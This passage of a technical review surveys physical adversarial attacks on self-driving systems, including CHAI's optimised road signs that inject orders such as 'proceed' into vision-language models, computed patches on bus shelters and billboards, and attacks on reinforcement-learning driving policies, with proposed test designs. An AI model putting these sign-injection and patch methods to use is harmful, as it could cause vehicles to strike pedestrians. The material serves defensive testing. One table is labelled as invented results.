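One way to attack these models is with a computed pattern. The camera image passes through a vision encoder, a network that turns it into lists of numbers called features, and the language model processes those features together with its typed instructions, or prompt. A pattern that distorts the features can lead the model to describe a clear road when someone is crossing it. Another way is to use a sign with legible words on it, such as an order to proceed. This attack works only if the model reads the words correctly and treats them as an instruction, so the features can be accurate. Security researchers call this prompt injection, a name that comes from similar attacks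 on chatbots. A legible sign is not strictly an adversarial patch, but an attacker would print it and put it up in the same way, so testers should try both.

### Why a sign can work when the model has recognised the hazard

A language model receives the developer's prompt, the features of the pedestrians and the words on the sign in a single input. Nothing reliably marks which words come from someone with authority over the car. The words on the sign can therefore change the model's conclusion without changing its description of the scene.

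In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to choose commands for a small robotic car facing another vehicle, which carried a sign with an order to proceed. The model's answer mentioned the vehicle, quoted the sign and warned that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended moving forward on the grounds that the sign suggested this was safe. A test that checked only whether the model had noticed the hazard would have missed this failure.

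Text in an image can also make a model misidentify what the image shows. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes this weakness in models built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

Obeying a sign is often correct, because road crews use signs to direct traffic. A test therefore needs a scene where obeying the sign is clearly dangerous, such as a crossing full of people.

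### How CHAI chose its signs, and how well they worked

In an early trial by Burbano's group, a sign with the word "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and succeeded in another, so the researchers searched for the wording and the appearance together. First, a language model proposed short commands, and the results of each attempt guided its next proposals. A second search then tried combinations of command and colours, kept the most successful ones and sampled more like them. The attacker needs to know the target's prompt and see its answers, but does not need its weights. As with most computed patches, each sign had to work on a set of photographs.

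The driving test used DriveLM, a system that asks a language model a chain of questions about six camera views before choosing an action. The researchers put these questions to GPT-4o and to InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model, without tuning either for driving. The photographs came from nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the action the attacker wanted.

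On the photographs used in the search, the signs succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL. The table gives the results for new photographs and for the small car, along with how often the model chose the attacker's action without a sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, CHAI sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, CHAI sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
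| Small car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL looks more resistant, but it chose the attacker's action in a third of the street photographs with no sign in view. The sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, and this increase is uncertain because each figure has a reported margin of 15 to 16 points. The sign raised GPT-4o's rate by 80 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rate to its better reading. If they are right, later models that read even better could be easier to attack this way, unless they are also trained to tell which signs to obey.

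Choosing the colours matters less than choosing the words. In a separate comparison of attacks meant to make the car proceed, GPT-4o obeyed commands in plain colours such as black and white 66% of the time. Randomly chosen commands in optimised colours succeeded 58% of the time, and the full method succeeded 84% of the time. A tester can therefore learn a lot from a few plain signs before running any search. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), the researchers do not yet fully understand why appearance makes a difference.

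For the small-car test, the researchers put a second robotic vehicle in the way, so that the correct command was to stop, and fixed printed signs to that vehicle or beside the route. UC Santa Cruz reports that the car drove itself through the halls of a building and that the signs overrode its navigation. But the percentages in the paper appear to come from photographs taken with the car's camera in different positions and lighting, and the paper gives no count of collisions. For the photographs without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that held the signs. A blank board or one with unrelated words would have been a better control, though the presence of a board or unrelated words seems unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 88%.

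The same researchers also tried a computed pattern, on a task in which a drone must choose the safer of two rooftops. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the rate of unsafe choices from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. They suggest that a model that reasons step by step is harder to mislead with a pattern aimed only at its final answer. But they tested the computed pattern on a third model, LLaVA-v1.6, with one kind of patch, so the results do not show that computed patterns are generally weaker than words.

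### Patterns on a bus shelter and a billboard

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates for computed patterns. They tested three research models designed for driving (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in two CARLA scenes. In the first, the car approached a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crossed, and a patch one metre square filled the advertising panel of a bus shelter. In the second, the car travelled at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and the patch was on a billboard and measured two metres by one.

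The three models write their answers in different formats, so the researchers compared the meaning of each answer with a target sentence:

loss = 1 − cos( e(answer), e(target) )

The function e turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and cos measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. An answer that matches the target exactly gives a loss of 0. At the crosswalk, the target sentence was advice to accelerate because the road was clear, and on the highway it was advice to turn right, towards the barrier. The researchers improved each patch using about 6,000 queries, without access to the models' weights.

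They sampled a frame every half second and measured the share of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action. Across both scenes, the share was 76.0% for Dolphins, 73.5% for OmniDrive and 75.0% for LeapVAD.

| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, crosswalk patch | Unsafe advice, highway patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
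| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

Under this attack, unlike with a legible sign, the descriptions often left out the pedestrian, as the last two columns show. But the pattern did not always work by hiding someone. LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and gave unsafe advice in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6%. The researchers could have overcounted mentions, however, because they searched for words such as "person" and "crossing", which would also match a sentence saying that the crossing is empty.

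The longest unbroken sequence of unsafe advice averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or about three to four seconds. This is long enough to defeat a simple vote over a few frames, but the exact duration is doubtful. The billboard patch was visible from 80 metres away, a distance a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds, which allows about seven samples. But the paper reports 8 to 12 samples per run, and an average longest sequence of 7.8 frames for LeapVAD on the highway.

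These rates are surprisingly high for such small patches. At the crosswalk scene's decision point, the patch spanned 5% to 7% of the image's width and covered less than 1% of its area. Dolphins works on images 336 pixels wide. If it shrinks the whole camera frame to that size, the patch is about 17 to 24 pixels across at that point, and smaller before it. The random views in the calculation included slight shifts and changes in brightness and contrast, but Fernandez and colleagues mention no changes in size and report no test with a meaningless pattern of the same size. The low rates without a patch show that something on the panel changed the models' advice, but not how much of the change required a computed pattern.

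### From a recommended action to a moving car

Fernandez and colleagues describe their experiments as closed-loop, but they report no data on collisions, paths, or steering and braking commands. A companion study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), uses the same models and scenes and describes recording the drives first, then collecting the models' answers to sampled frames. The models' advice therefore probably did not control the car. The figures of 73.5% to 76.0% measure how often that advice was bad, and converting them into a crash rate would require knowing what the rest of the software would do with it.

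Suppose a model recommends accelerating in three samples out of four and braking in the fourth. If the controller commits to a stop after a single recommendation to brake, the car stops. If it follows only the latest recommendation, the car brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second, slows by about 11 km/h, and then speeds up again. In both cases, 75% of the model's recommendations are unsafe. The outcome also depends on how far away the car is when the model recovers. A car at 30 km/h needs about 6 metres to stop when it brakes hard, so a model that recovers at 10 metres may still prevent a collision, but one that recovers at 3 metres will not.

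The software sometimes leaves no such gap. Burbano's group ran the drone task in a closed-loop simulator, where the language model chose between a clear rooftop and one covered in debris, and the drone landed on the roof it chose. Without a sign, the model always chose the clear roof. A sign on the debris-covered roof led it to choose that one in 92% of runs. One wrong answer was enough to misdirect the drone because no check or repeated query corrected it. A car makes many smaller decisions during an approach, so it has more chances both to recover and to go wrong.

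A driving model's text can also contradict its actions. At the junction without a sign, for example, SimLingo drove on, although a tester who scored only its text would have expected it to stop.

### Patches that transfer between models

In the companion study, Fernandez and colleagues computed a separate patch for each model and tested it on the other two, running each combination five times. The table gives the share of frames with unsafe advice at the crosswalk.

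| Patch computed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the highway, the transferred patches reached 61.7% to 74.3%, a far steadier result than Chen and colleagues found for transfer between older sign detectors.

The researchers attribute much of the transfer between models to similar vision encoders, which is why they group Dolphins with LeapVAD. Their results give this explanation little support. The best transfer was from LeapVAD to OmniDrive, although they place these two models in different groups, and OmniDrive's patch worked better on LeapVAD than Dolphins' patch did. Another possible explanation is that any conspicuous pattern on the panel disrupts all three models. They could have tested this with a random pattern.

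The paper reports each result mainly as a transfer rate, which is a patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the original one. A patch that was weak on its original model can therefore have a high transfer rate with only modest success on the new one. By this formula, LeapVAD's patch has a transfer rate of 72.1 / 71.7, or 1.01, on OmniDrive, but the paper prints 0.85, which results from dividing by the 84.4% success rate of OmniDrive's own patch. The other study gives that patch's success rate as 71.8%. These discrepancies don't overturn the finding that the patches transferred, but they are a reason to treat the individual percentages as approximate.

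In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) found much weaker effects on a different set of models. They added patches to 992 nuScenes photographs to try to make 12 general-purpose models report a stop sign that was not there. They computed each patch using three versions of CLIP, adjusting it until the features of the whole photograph resembled those of a picture of a stop sign. The patch covered about 1% of the image and changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so it looked like a slight discolouration.

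In the planning test, the researchers asked each model to choose a moving car's next action from five options. They counted an attack as successful only if the model chose its action because of the phantom sign. Success rates ranged from 10.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-max to 38.5% for LLaVA-v1.6, with GPT-4o at 37.4%. Two older kinds of patch, adapted to the same size, succeeded at most 7.4% of the time. This rough control suggests that the models were responding to the particular pattern and not just to a mark on the picture.

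Guo's group tested patches in ten real scenes, first applied digitally and then printed. On Llama 3.2, the attack worked in five scenes with digital patches and three with printed ones. The count fell from five to two on GPT-4o, from three to two on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from two to one on Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are rough because there were only ten scenes, but they show that some of the effect survives printing.

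The digital rates also depend on the attacker knowing the exact photograph, because the researchers computed a new patch for each one. Burbano's group measured how much this knowledge helps in the drone task. Signs designed for a single view succeeded 84% of the time on that view but 48% on new ones, while signs designed for many views succeeded 71% of the time on new ones. Developers should therefore give more weight to tests on views the attacker did not use.

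### Newer models that produce a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are closer to what a manufacturer might put in a car. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its causes. A separate component, the action expert, then produces the path using both the written explanation and the language model's internal record of the images and prompt. An attack could therefore change either the path or the explanation without changing the other.

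In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 by changing the text prompt but not the camera images. They added errors of the kind a speech-recognition system might make, such as scrambled words, odd capitals and stray characters. They tested the attacks on 50 clips in a simulator where the car followed the model's path. An attack counted as successful if, for several consecutive steps, the car strayed sufficiently farther from the reference route than it had with clean text. Attacks succeeded in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. When the model's explanation changed a lot, the path often barely changed, and some large changes in the path came with little change in the explanation.

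Unlike CHAI and the bus-shelter study, this is a true closed-loop result on a recent driving model, but it concerns typed text, not signs. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues gave Alpamayo malicious instructions in clean, correctly spelled text, the models largely ignored them. This counts against applying CHAI's rates to such models, because a model that disregards a dangerous order in its own prompt may well disregard one on a poster. The researchers left attacks through the camera to future work. They describe a related attack, TRAP, which used adversarial patches to alter a robot's written reasoning and, through it, the robot's actions. TRAP used white-box access and targeted robots that handle objects.

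*VLADriveBench* (2026) offers a way to measure how much Alpamayo's explanation affects the path it produces. The test replaces the explanation with chosen text, keeps the image features the same, and lets the action component produce a path. If an explanation that falsely reports a clear road makes the car drive on, an attacker has reason to target the reasoning. If the path hardly changes, a sign that alters only the explanation should do little harm, and the tester should concentrate on patterns that change the path directly.

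### What this means for cars on the road

None of these studies tested a production car. Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD are research models, while CHAI and *PhysPatch* used general-purpose models that are old by late-2026 standards. Guo and colleagues left out Dolphins and DriveLM because they judged them too closely fitted to particular datasets to be representative. That was reasonable for a study of general models, but manufacturers tune their models for driving, which could teach a model to ignore commands from strangers or make it fail in new ways.

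The surrounding software matters at least as much. Cars like those of Waymo and NVIDIA's customers do not rely on the language model alone, so a sign that fools the model might have no effect on the car or only make it hesitate. The studies are better evidence about cars that pass a model's advice straight to the controls, and they give developers good reason to include in any such car an independent check for people and vehicles in its path.

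Bench2Drive is a practical way to run the missing test. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) already uses its dangerous scenarios in closed loop with 15 unsafe instructions, such as an order to cross a junction without waiting, but gives the instructions to the model as text. A tester could put the instruction on a roadside sign instead and repeat each run with no sign, a blank board, unrelated words, a plain command, and a computed pattern of the same size. Each time, the tester would record the model's description of the scene, its recommendation, the planned path, the brake and steering commands, and whether the car hit anything. Comparing the blank-board and attack runs would show which stage the attack changed first and whether it led to a collision.

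## Testing policies trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the planners and language models discussed so far learned to drive mainly from examples. Reinforcement learning lets a policy practice in situations that careful drivers rarely get into, which might help a car recover after a patch misleads it. But nobody appears to have published a test of such a policy against an adversarial pattern on a road sign, so testers have to rely on theory, a few experiments with patterns on or beside the road, and a larger number of digital attacks.

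### States, actions and long-run value

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. A state contains everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's speed and its distance from a stop line. The policy chooses an action, such as braking, then the world moves to a new state and the simulator pays a reward. The value of a state is the total reward the policy can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

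value = average of ( r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … )

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose each step of driving earns 1 point, braking earns nothing, and crossing a stop line without stopping carries a penalty of 20 points. The car will cross the line on its third step unless it brakes, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Driving on is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (1 − 20) = −13.5 and braking is worth 0, so training favours braking even though driving on earns more at first. If the penalty were only 2 points, driving on would be worth 1.1 and training would favour running the sign. Testers should therefore find out how heavily the training penalised running a stop sign before they test a patch.

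### A false observation of the true world

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an attacker can change what the policy observes but not the world itself. If the true state is s, the policy chooses its action from a falsified observation ν(s), while the next state and the reward still depend on s.

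In the stop-sign example, a falsified observation might show the same road without the sign. Driving on would then be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 ≈ 2.7, so the policy drives on. But the sign is still there, so the car earns −13.5.

An attacker with no limits could replace the observation with anything, so the model only allows replacements from a set B(s). In most experiments, this set contains every observation in which each number is within a small amount of its true value.

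Zhang and colleagues proved that any fixed policy has a strongest possible attacker within these limits, and that a repeated calculation converges on the policy's value under that attacker. They also showed that the best policy without an attacker can be a poor choice with one. In their three-state example, the attacker makes the states look like one another, and the normally best policy then earns no reward, while a random policy still earns some. In some problems no policy is best in every state, so designers have to accept worse results in some states to get better results in others.

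Another of their theorems limits the damage an attacker can do:

largest loss of value ≤ 2 × [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × R × D

R is the largest possible reward for a single step, and D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed falsification can cause. The theorem gives designers a reason to train policies whose actions change little when the observation changes, but it is a very weak guarantee for a car. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier on D is about 19,800, while the value can never exceed 100, so the theorem rules out a loss of all the value only if D is below about 0.5 percentage points.

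### Why a patch is a restricted attacker

A patch also changes the observation and leaves the true state alone. If p is the printed pattern, the falsified observation is

ν(s) = the camera's view of state s with p on the sign

The general attacker can choose a different falsification for every state, but someone who prints a patch chooses p once and must use it for the whole approach. The pattern changes only the pixels that show the sign, so it has no effect when the sign is out of view. The car's reaction also affects later camera images, since a swerve caused by the patch may take the sign out of view.

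A policy that withstands every observation in B(s) will withstand any patch whose views all belong to that set. But the usual sets exclude patches, because they allow only small changes to each number in the observation, and a patch makes large changes to a few pixels. Passing a standard digital test is therefore little evidence that a policy withstands patches. Failing one is also weak evidence that a patch would succeed, because the attacker in the test may have made changes that a printed sheet can't. For example, Bouzidi and colleagues' patches lowered GTRS-Dense's driving score by at most 3.3%, but their digital changes to the whole image lowered it by far more.

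The analysis by Zhang's group assumes that the falsification follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. A printed patch fits this assumption if the state includes the light and weather, but a projected image that an operator keeps changing does not.

### How a sign patch reaches the action

How a patch affects braking depends on what the policy receives as input. Some policies receive a list of objects from a separate perception module. A patch can affect such a policy only by changing the list, for example by making the detector miss the stop sign for so long that the tracker deletes it. The earlier results on detectors, trackers and braking distances should apply almost unchanged, with the policy in place of the planner. The main uncertainty is how the policy handles a list that keeps changing. If the simulator always supplied perfect lists during training, the policy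 was never trained on a sign that disappears and comes back, and it may release the brakes each time the sign disappears.

Other policies turn camera pixels directly into actions. They may not output sign detections, so the tester needs control runs with and without the sign, as for any end-to-end planner. An attacker can compute the patch to change the braking or steering command directly. The results on end-to-end planners are the best guide to these policies, including the finding that ordinary software running after the network can override a bad command.

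Developers can also take a model trained on examples, such as an imitation-trained planner or a vision-language model, and use rewards to refine its choices. The reward stage may change how the model acts on image features without much changing the vision encoder that produces them. If so, a patch that distorted the features before this stage will still distort them afterwards, and only the model's response to them can differ. Where a planner scores a fixed set of candidate paths, rewards may adjust the scores, but a patch could still change how the paths rank.

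This last approach and mixed designs are the most relevant to current systems with public descriptions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 learned from examples, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 adds a stage of reinforcement learning. Waymo's reward-trained driver receives both explicit objects and learned features, so a patch could affect it through either. Manufacturers have published too little to show how many cars on sale use a reward-trained policy. Learning to drive from pixels by trial and error alone appears to be limited to research, because it takes an enormous amount of practice even in simulation.

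### Patterns on and beside the road

*Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to comparing training methods. It tested two drivers that then came with the CARLA simulator, one trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning, on simulated roads with black lines painted at many positions and angles. Some lines caused both drivers to commit infractions, and the driver trained by reinforcement learning did worse.

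This is weak evidence against reward training. The reward-trained driver already did worse than the imitation-trained driver on roads it had not trained on, so the researchers concentrated on the imitation-trained driver in the rest of their work. The two networks also differed in ways other than their training. In addition, the lines were on the road rather than on signs, and the researchers searched for effective ones with a simple sweep through the possible positions.

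Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, computed a pattern specifically to attack a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. They used CarRacing, a simple game that gives the policy a greyscale view of the track from above. They fixed the pattern, a 25-by-30-pixel rectangle, to the ground beside the track and tried to steer the car to a chosen position off the track within 25 time steps.

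To compute the pattern, they needed to know how a change in one frame would affect the car many steps later, but the game provides no gradients. They therefore trained another network to predict the next image from the current image and action. They could then work backwards from the car's final position to the pixels of the pattern, using this network and the policy's weights. Finally, they measured how much the pattern reduced the total reward over the 25 steps.

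| Stretch of track | Change in reward, random pattern | Change in reward, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0% | −17.7% |
| Left turn | 0% | −32.3% |
| Right turn | −10.7% | −32.2% |

The random pattern is a good control and shows that most of the effect came from computing the pattern. But a drop in reward does not measure how dangerous the drive was. On the straight, the attackers wanted the car to leave the track completely, but it only partly left. The computed pattern was also very strong, since it could change each pixel by up to 90% of the full range. With a limit of 10%, it changed the car's actions no more than the random pattern did.

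Buddareddygari and colleagues tested how much the position of the finished pattern mattered. The pattern worked as well or better when it was closer to the track, and less well once part of it was out of view. When they extended the attack from 25 to 30 steps, the car ended up farther from the target on average because it had driven past the pattern. A patch on a road sign likewise stops affecting the camera once the car has passed it.

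These results show that a fixed pattern can mislead a reward-trained policy over many steps, but not how well a sign patch would work. The rectangle filled roughly 8% of the game's standard 96-by-96-pixel image, while a stop sign 20 metres away fills less than 0.1% of a typical high-definition camera image. The game also shows the road from above, so the pattern stayed the same size as the car approached and didn't have to work both from far away and close up.

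A later experiment used a more realistic driver. In *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) used recorded drives to train a camera-based CARLA driver, usually called Rails. They assumed that other traffic would behave as recorded whatever the car did. This let them calculate the value of each possible action at many positions, speeds and headings around the recorded path, without driving the car through them. They then trained a network to choose high-value actions from the camera image and the car's speed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) classes this as model-based reinforcement learning, though the driver did not learn by trial and error.

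In tests in 2025, Wong and colleagues used patches on the road to stop three driving agents, including Rails. Rails outputs control commands rather than a path, so the attack directly increased its braking command. This is the best direct evidence that a patch can defeat a reward-trained driver in closed loop, but the test used only one stretch of road and assumed a white-box attacker. The patch covered at least four square metres, several times the area of a stop sign.

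The same kind of attack stopped the two imitation-trained agents, TCP and NEAT, so reward training gave Rails no visible protection. The test cannot show whether Rails was easier or harder to stop than the others, because each agent received its own patch and the networks differed. The researchers tried steering attacks only on TCP and NEAT, so they did not test whether Rails could recover from being pushed off course.

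Rails would also be a doubtful choice for a test with stop signs. It rewards the policy for stopping in zones where the car should stand still, and Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl give red lights and nearby traffic as examples. Unless the zones also included stop signs, the reward did little to teach the policy about them.

### Digital attacks on the policy's observations

Most attacks on driving policies trained by reinforcement learning change the policy's input directly and involve no camera. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, attacked policies making a left turn across traffic in the SUMO simulator. Each policy received numbers for its own car's speed and heading and for the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, and it controlled only the car's acceleration. The attacker was another reinforcement learning policy, rewarded only for causing a collision. At each step,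 it decided whether to attack and which action to provoke.

The researchers attacked four policies, using two methods of computing the false numbers on each, and ran 100 trials per combination. The car collided in 88% to 98% of trials, after an average of 2.0 to 3.4 attacks in a drive of up to 30 steps. Their abstract reports a collision rate above 90% within three attacks in most cases, but only four of the eight combinations meet both conditions. In lighter traffic, collision rates were between 64% and 84%, and under one policy the car crashed in 32% of trials without any attack.

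Timing and direction made a large difference. In the main test, an attacker that provoked random actions at nearly every step, about 22 to 26 times per drive, caused collisions in only 38% to 76% of trials. An attacker using a printed patch cannot time it to the moment when a car is crossing in front of oncoming traffic, or switch from one false speed to another two steps later. Fan and colleagues describe their attack as black-box, but they computed the false numbers with FGSM and PGD, which normally need the target's gradients.

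The input contained no road signs, so no sign patch could have affected these policies. A patch on a vehicle might affect them, but probably in a different way from the digital attacks, which changed the input numbers by limited amounts. A patch that hides a vehicle could make the perception module leave it off the list. The 90% figure shows the risk to policies whose inputs an attacker can edit, for example after breaking into the car's computer, and should not be used to estimate what a printed sign can do.

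### Does learning by trial help?

Careful drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get back. A network that imitates them may handle the first small error badly, which leads to a larger one. Reinforcement learning addresses this weakness by taking the policy into off-course positions through trial and error and rewarding it for returning. The training of Rails covered similar positions by calculation, assigning values to positions across a square about 32 metres wide, at four ranges of speed and five headings. If a patch pushed a car driven by Rails half a metre to the left, the car would be in a position its training had covered.

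Learning to recover from errors should help most against steering attacks, where the car can correct its path once the pattern is out of view. It should help much less against a patch that hides a stop sign. A car at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop even if it brakes hard, so a policy that recognises the sign only 10 metres from the line cannot stop in time.

The imitation-trained driver could also correct itself after a swerve. Boloor and colleagues attributed this to its training, during which the developers randomly shifted the car's starting position. The ability to recover may therefore come from practice in unusual positions, whether or not the training uses rewards.

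Reward training may also make policies more vulnerable to patches. If a simulator draws every stop sign from the same few models, a policy can earn full reward by braking for a red area at the right height, without using the octagonal shape or the word. An attacker would then need to remove or imitate only that one cue. Designers of rewards already have to guard against similar shortcuts. For example, Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl gave a bonus for braking where the car should stop, but did not let it accumulate, because that could have rewarded the policy for seeking out places to brake.

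Nobody has shown that policies trained by reinforcement learning depend on narrower visual cues than those trained by imitation. Boloor's group found that the imitation-trained network relied on a narrow cue, mainly following the double yellow line on a right-hand bend. With black lines painted on the road, the network responded much as it did to the kerb on a left-hand bend and steered left.

The vision encoder is a more definite concern. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes patches that target the internal image features of robot-control models. Such an attack does not depend on how the rest of the model learned to choose actions. Reinforcement learning could reduce the effect by teaching the model to rely on other features, but only if training included views in which the usual features were unreliable.

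Tests of Alpamayo hint at what the reward stage changes. Corrupted text prompts changed the car's path less often with Alpamayo 1.5 than with Alpamayo 1, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues concluded that the reward stage can increase the danger when an attack succeeds. Success rates alone would not reveal such an increase. Because these attacks used text, they don't show how a patch would affect the models.

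Results about encoders and detectors are likely to apply to driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, because those parts process the image in much the same way however the policy is later trained. This is less likely for results about how far a car drifts after a mistake.

### Training against an attacker

Attacking a policy during training is the obvious way to make it more robust. This works fairly well for image classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues found that simply adding attacked observations often made reinforcement learning unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. In earlier research on the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, such training raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5. The method is difficult partly because a policy's actions determine what it experiences next. If attacks make a driving policy crash at every junction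 early in training, it gets little practice at driving through one.

Zhang's group instead added a penalty to the training objective whenever a small change in the observation would change the policy's choice of action. This made policies considerably more robust in games and simulated control tasks, and in several tasks it also improved their performance when there was no attack. The group also designed two new attacks, because existing ones relied on value estimates learned during the policy's training, which can mislead the attacker. Testers should try more than one attack method before they call a policy robust.

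In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang and Chen (2021) trained the attacker as a second policy, alternating between improving it and improving the agent. They also found that an agent with a memory of earlier observations can be more robust. A driving policy with memory could keep braking for a stop sign it saw at 40 metres even if a patch hid the sign at 25 metres. It could also remember a false sign, as some production cars do.

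Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this approach to driving with a method called IGCARL. Earlier attackers usually tried to reduce the driving policy's total reward, which they could do by making the ride slow or uncomfortable. IGCARL's attacker is rewarded only for causing collisions and plans over many steps. The driving policy trains against it under two constraints, one meant to keep its actions safe when there is no attack and the other to keep its actions under attack close to those it would otherwise take.

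The researchers tested IGCARL on the same left turn in SUMO, again with a list of numbers as input. The table gives the share of drives completed without a collision. SAC is a standard training method, and DARRL is an earlier robust one.

| Largest change to any input | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
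| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

According to the abstract, IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9%. That figure is the relative gain over DARRL at the largest limit, where the difference is 19 percentage points. At the smallest limit, IGCARL did slightly worse than both other methods in the table.

DARRL and IGCARL also did better at a limit of 0.05 than at 0.03. An attacker allowed to make larger changes can always choose smaller ones, so the larger limit should never be easier for the same driver to withstand. Unless the researchers trained a separate driver for each limit, the attack at 0.05 was probably weaker than it could have been, and the 87.2% overstates IGCARL's robustness. This resembles the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues use as a warning sign.

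IGCARL also had the advantage of having trained against the kind of attacker used in the test. Fan and colleagues also tried random noise and a one-step attack based on gradients, and IGCARL's actions changed little under either, but for these attacks they measured changes in acceleration, not collisions. In their results, steady actions under the one-step attack did not guarantee few crashes under a stronger one. Apart from IGCARL, the steadiest policy under the one-step attack was trained with another standard method, TD3, and it crashed often when the attacker planned ahead. In lighter and denser traffic, IGCARL's lead over DARRL at the largest limit was about 10 percentage points.

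Some defences change the input instead of the training. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each observation with the nearest entry in a learned set of typical values before passing it to the policy. This often removes a small shift, because the original and the altered observation have the same nearest entry. The method worked well for simulated robots whose inputs were short lists of numbers. It is unlikely to remove the effect of a patch, which changes its part of the image too much for the nearest entry to stay the same.

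No one has tested these methods against a printed patch on a driving task. To prepare a policy for such a patch, developers would probably have to train it with patterns fixed to signs in the simulated scene, then test it with new patterns computed after training.

### The missing comparison

A fair test of reward training would compare two driving systems that are as similar as possible apart from their training. Both would start with the same vision encoder and use the same camera, the same network for choosing actions and the same control software. One would learn by imitating an expert that stops at stop signs, and the other from a reward with a large penalty for running them. Developers would train both until they drove equally well on clean roads, which would avoid the main weakness of the 2019 comparison. Each system would also have to stop at the clean sign and drive on when the sign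 was absent.

The test should include two versions of the imitation-trained driver, one with practice at recovering from off-course positions and one without. If the version with practice recovers as well as the reward-trained driver, the benefit comes from the practice and not from the reward. Training one reward-trained and imitation-trained pair with a frozen encoder and another with a trainable encoder would also help. A frozen encoder produces identical features for both drivers, so any difference under attack must come from how they use those features.

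The tester would print a set of patches computed on a public sign detector and show the same ones to both drivers, along with plain and random patches of the same size. The tester would then compute a fresh patch for each driver with the same objective, such as reducing the braking command while the car can still stop in time, and the same amount of computing. Each fresh patch would face both drivers. Invented results show why this is necessary:

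| Patch computed for | Imitation-trained driver runs the sign | Reward-trained driver runs the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained driver | 70% | 25% |
| Reward-trained driver | 30% | 65% |

When each driver faces a patch computed for it, the violation rate is 70% for the imitation-trained driver and 65% for the reward-trained driver. With the patch computed for the imitation-trained driver, the reward-trained driver's rate is only 25%. A tester who used only that patch would attribute the whole drop from 70% to 25% to reward training, when most of it comes from the patch transferring poorly between drivers.

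The test has to run in closed loop and at several speeds. CARLA is suitable for the main trials if the tester puts scans of the printed sheets on the simulated signs, so that printing errors are included. The tester could then repeat the most important trials with the printed sheets, using a small research vehicle on a closed course. For each run, the tester would record whether the car crossed the line, its speed there, any collision, and whether it returned to its lane after a swerve. Total reward is a poor measure because the imitation-trained driver never learned to maximise it, and because it can fall when a car merely slows down.

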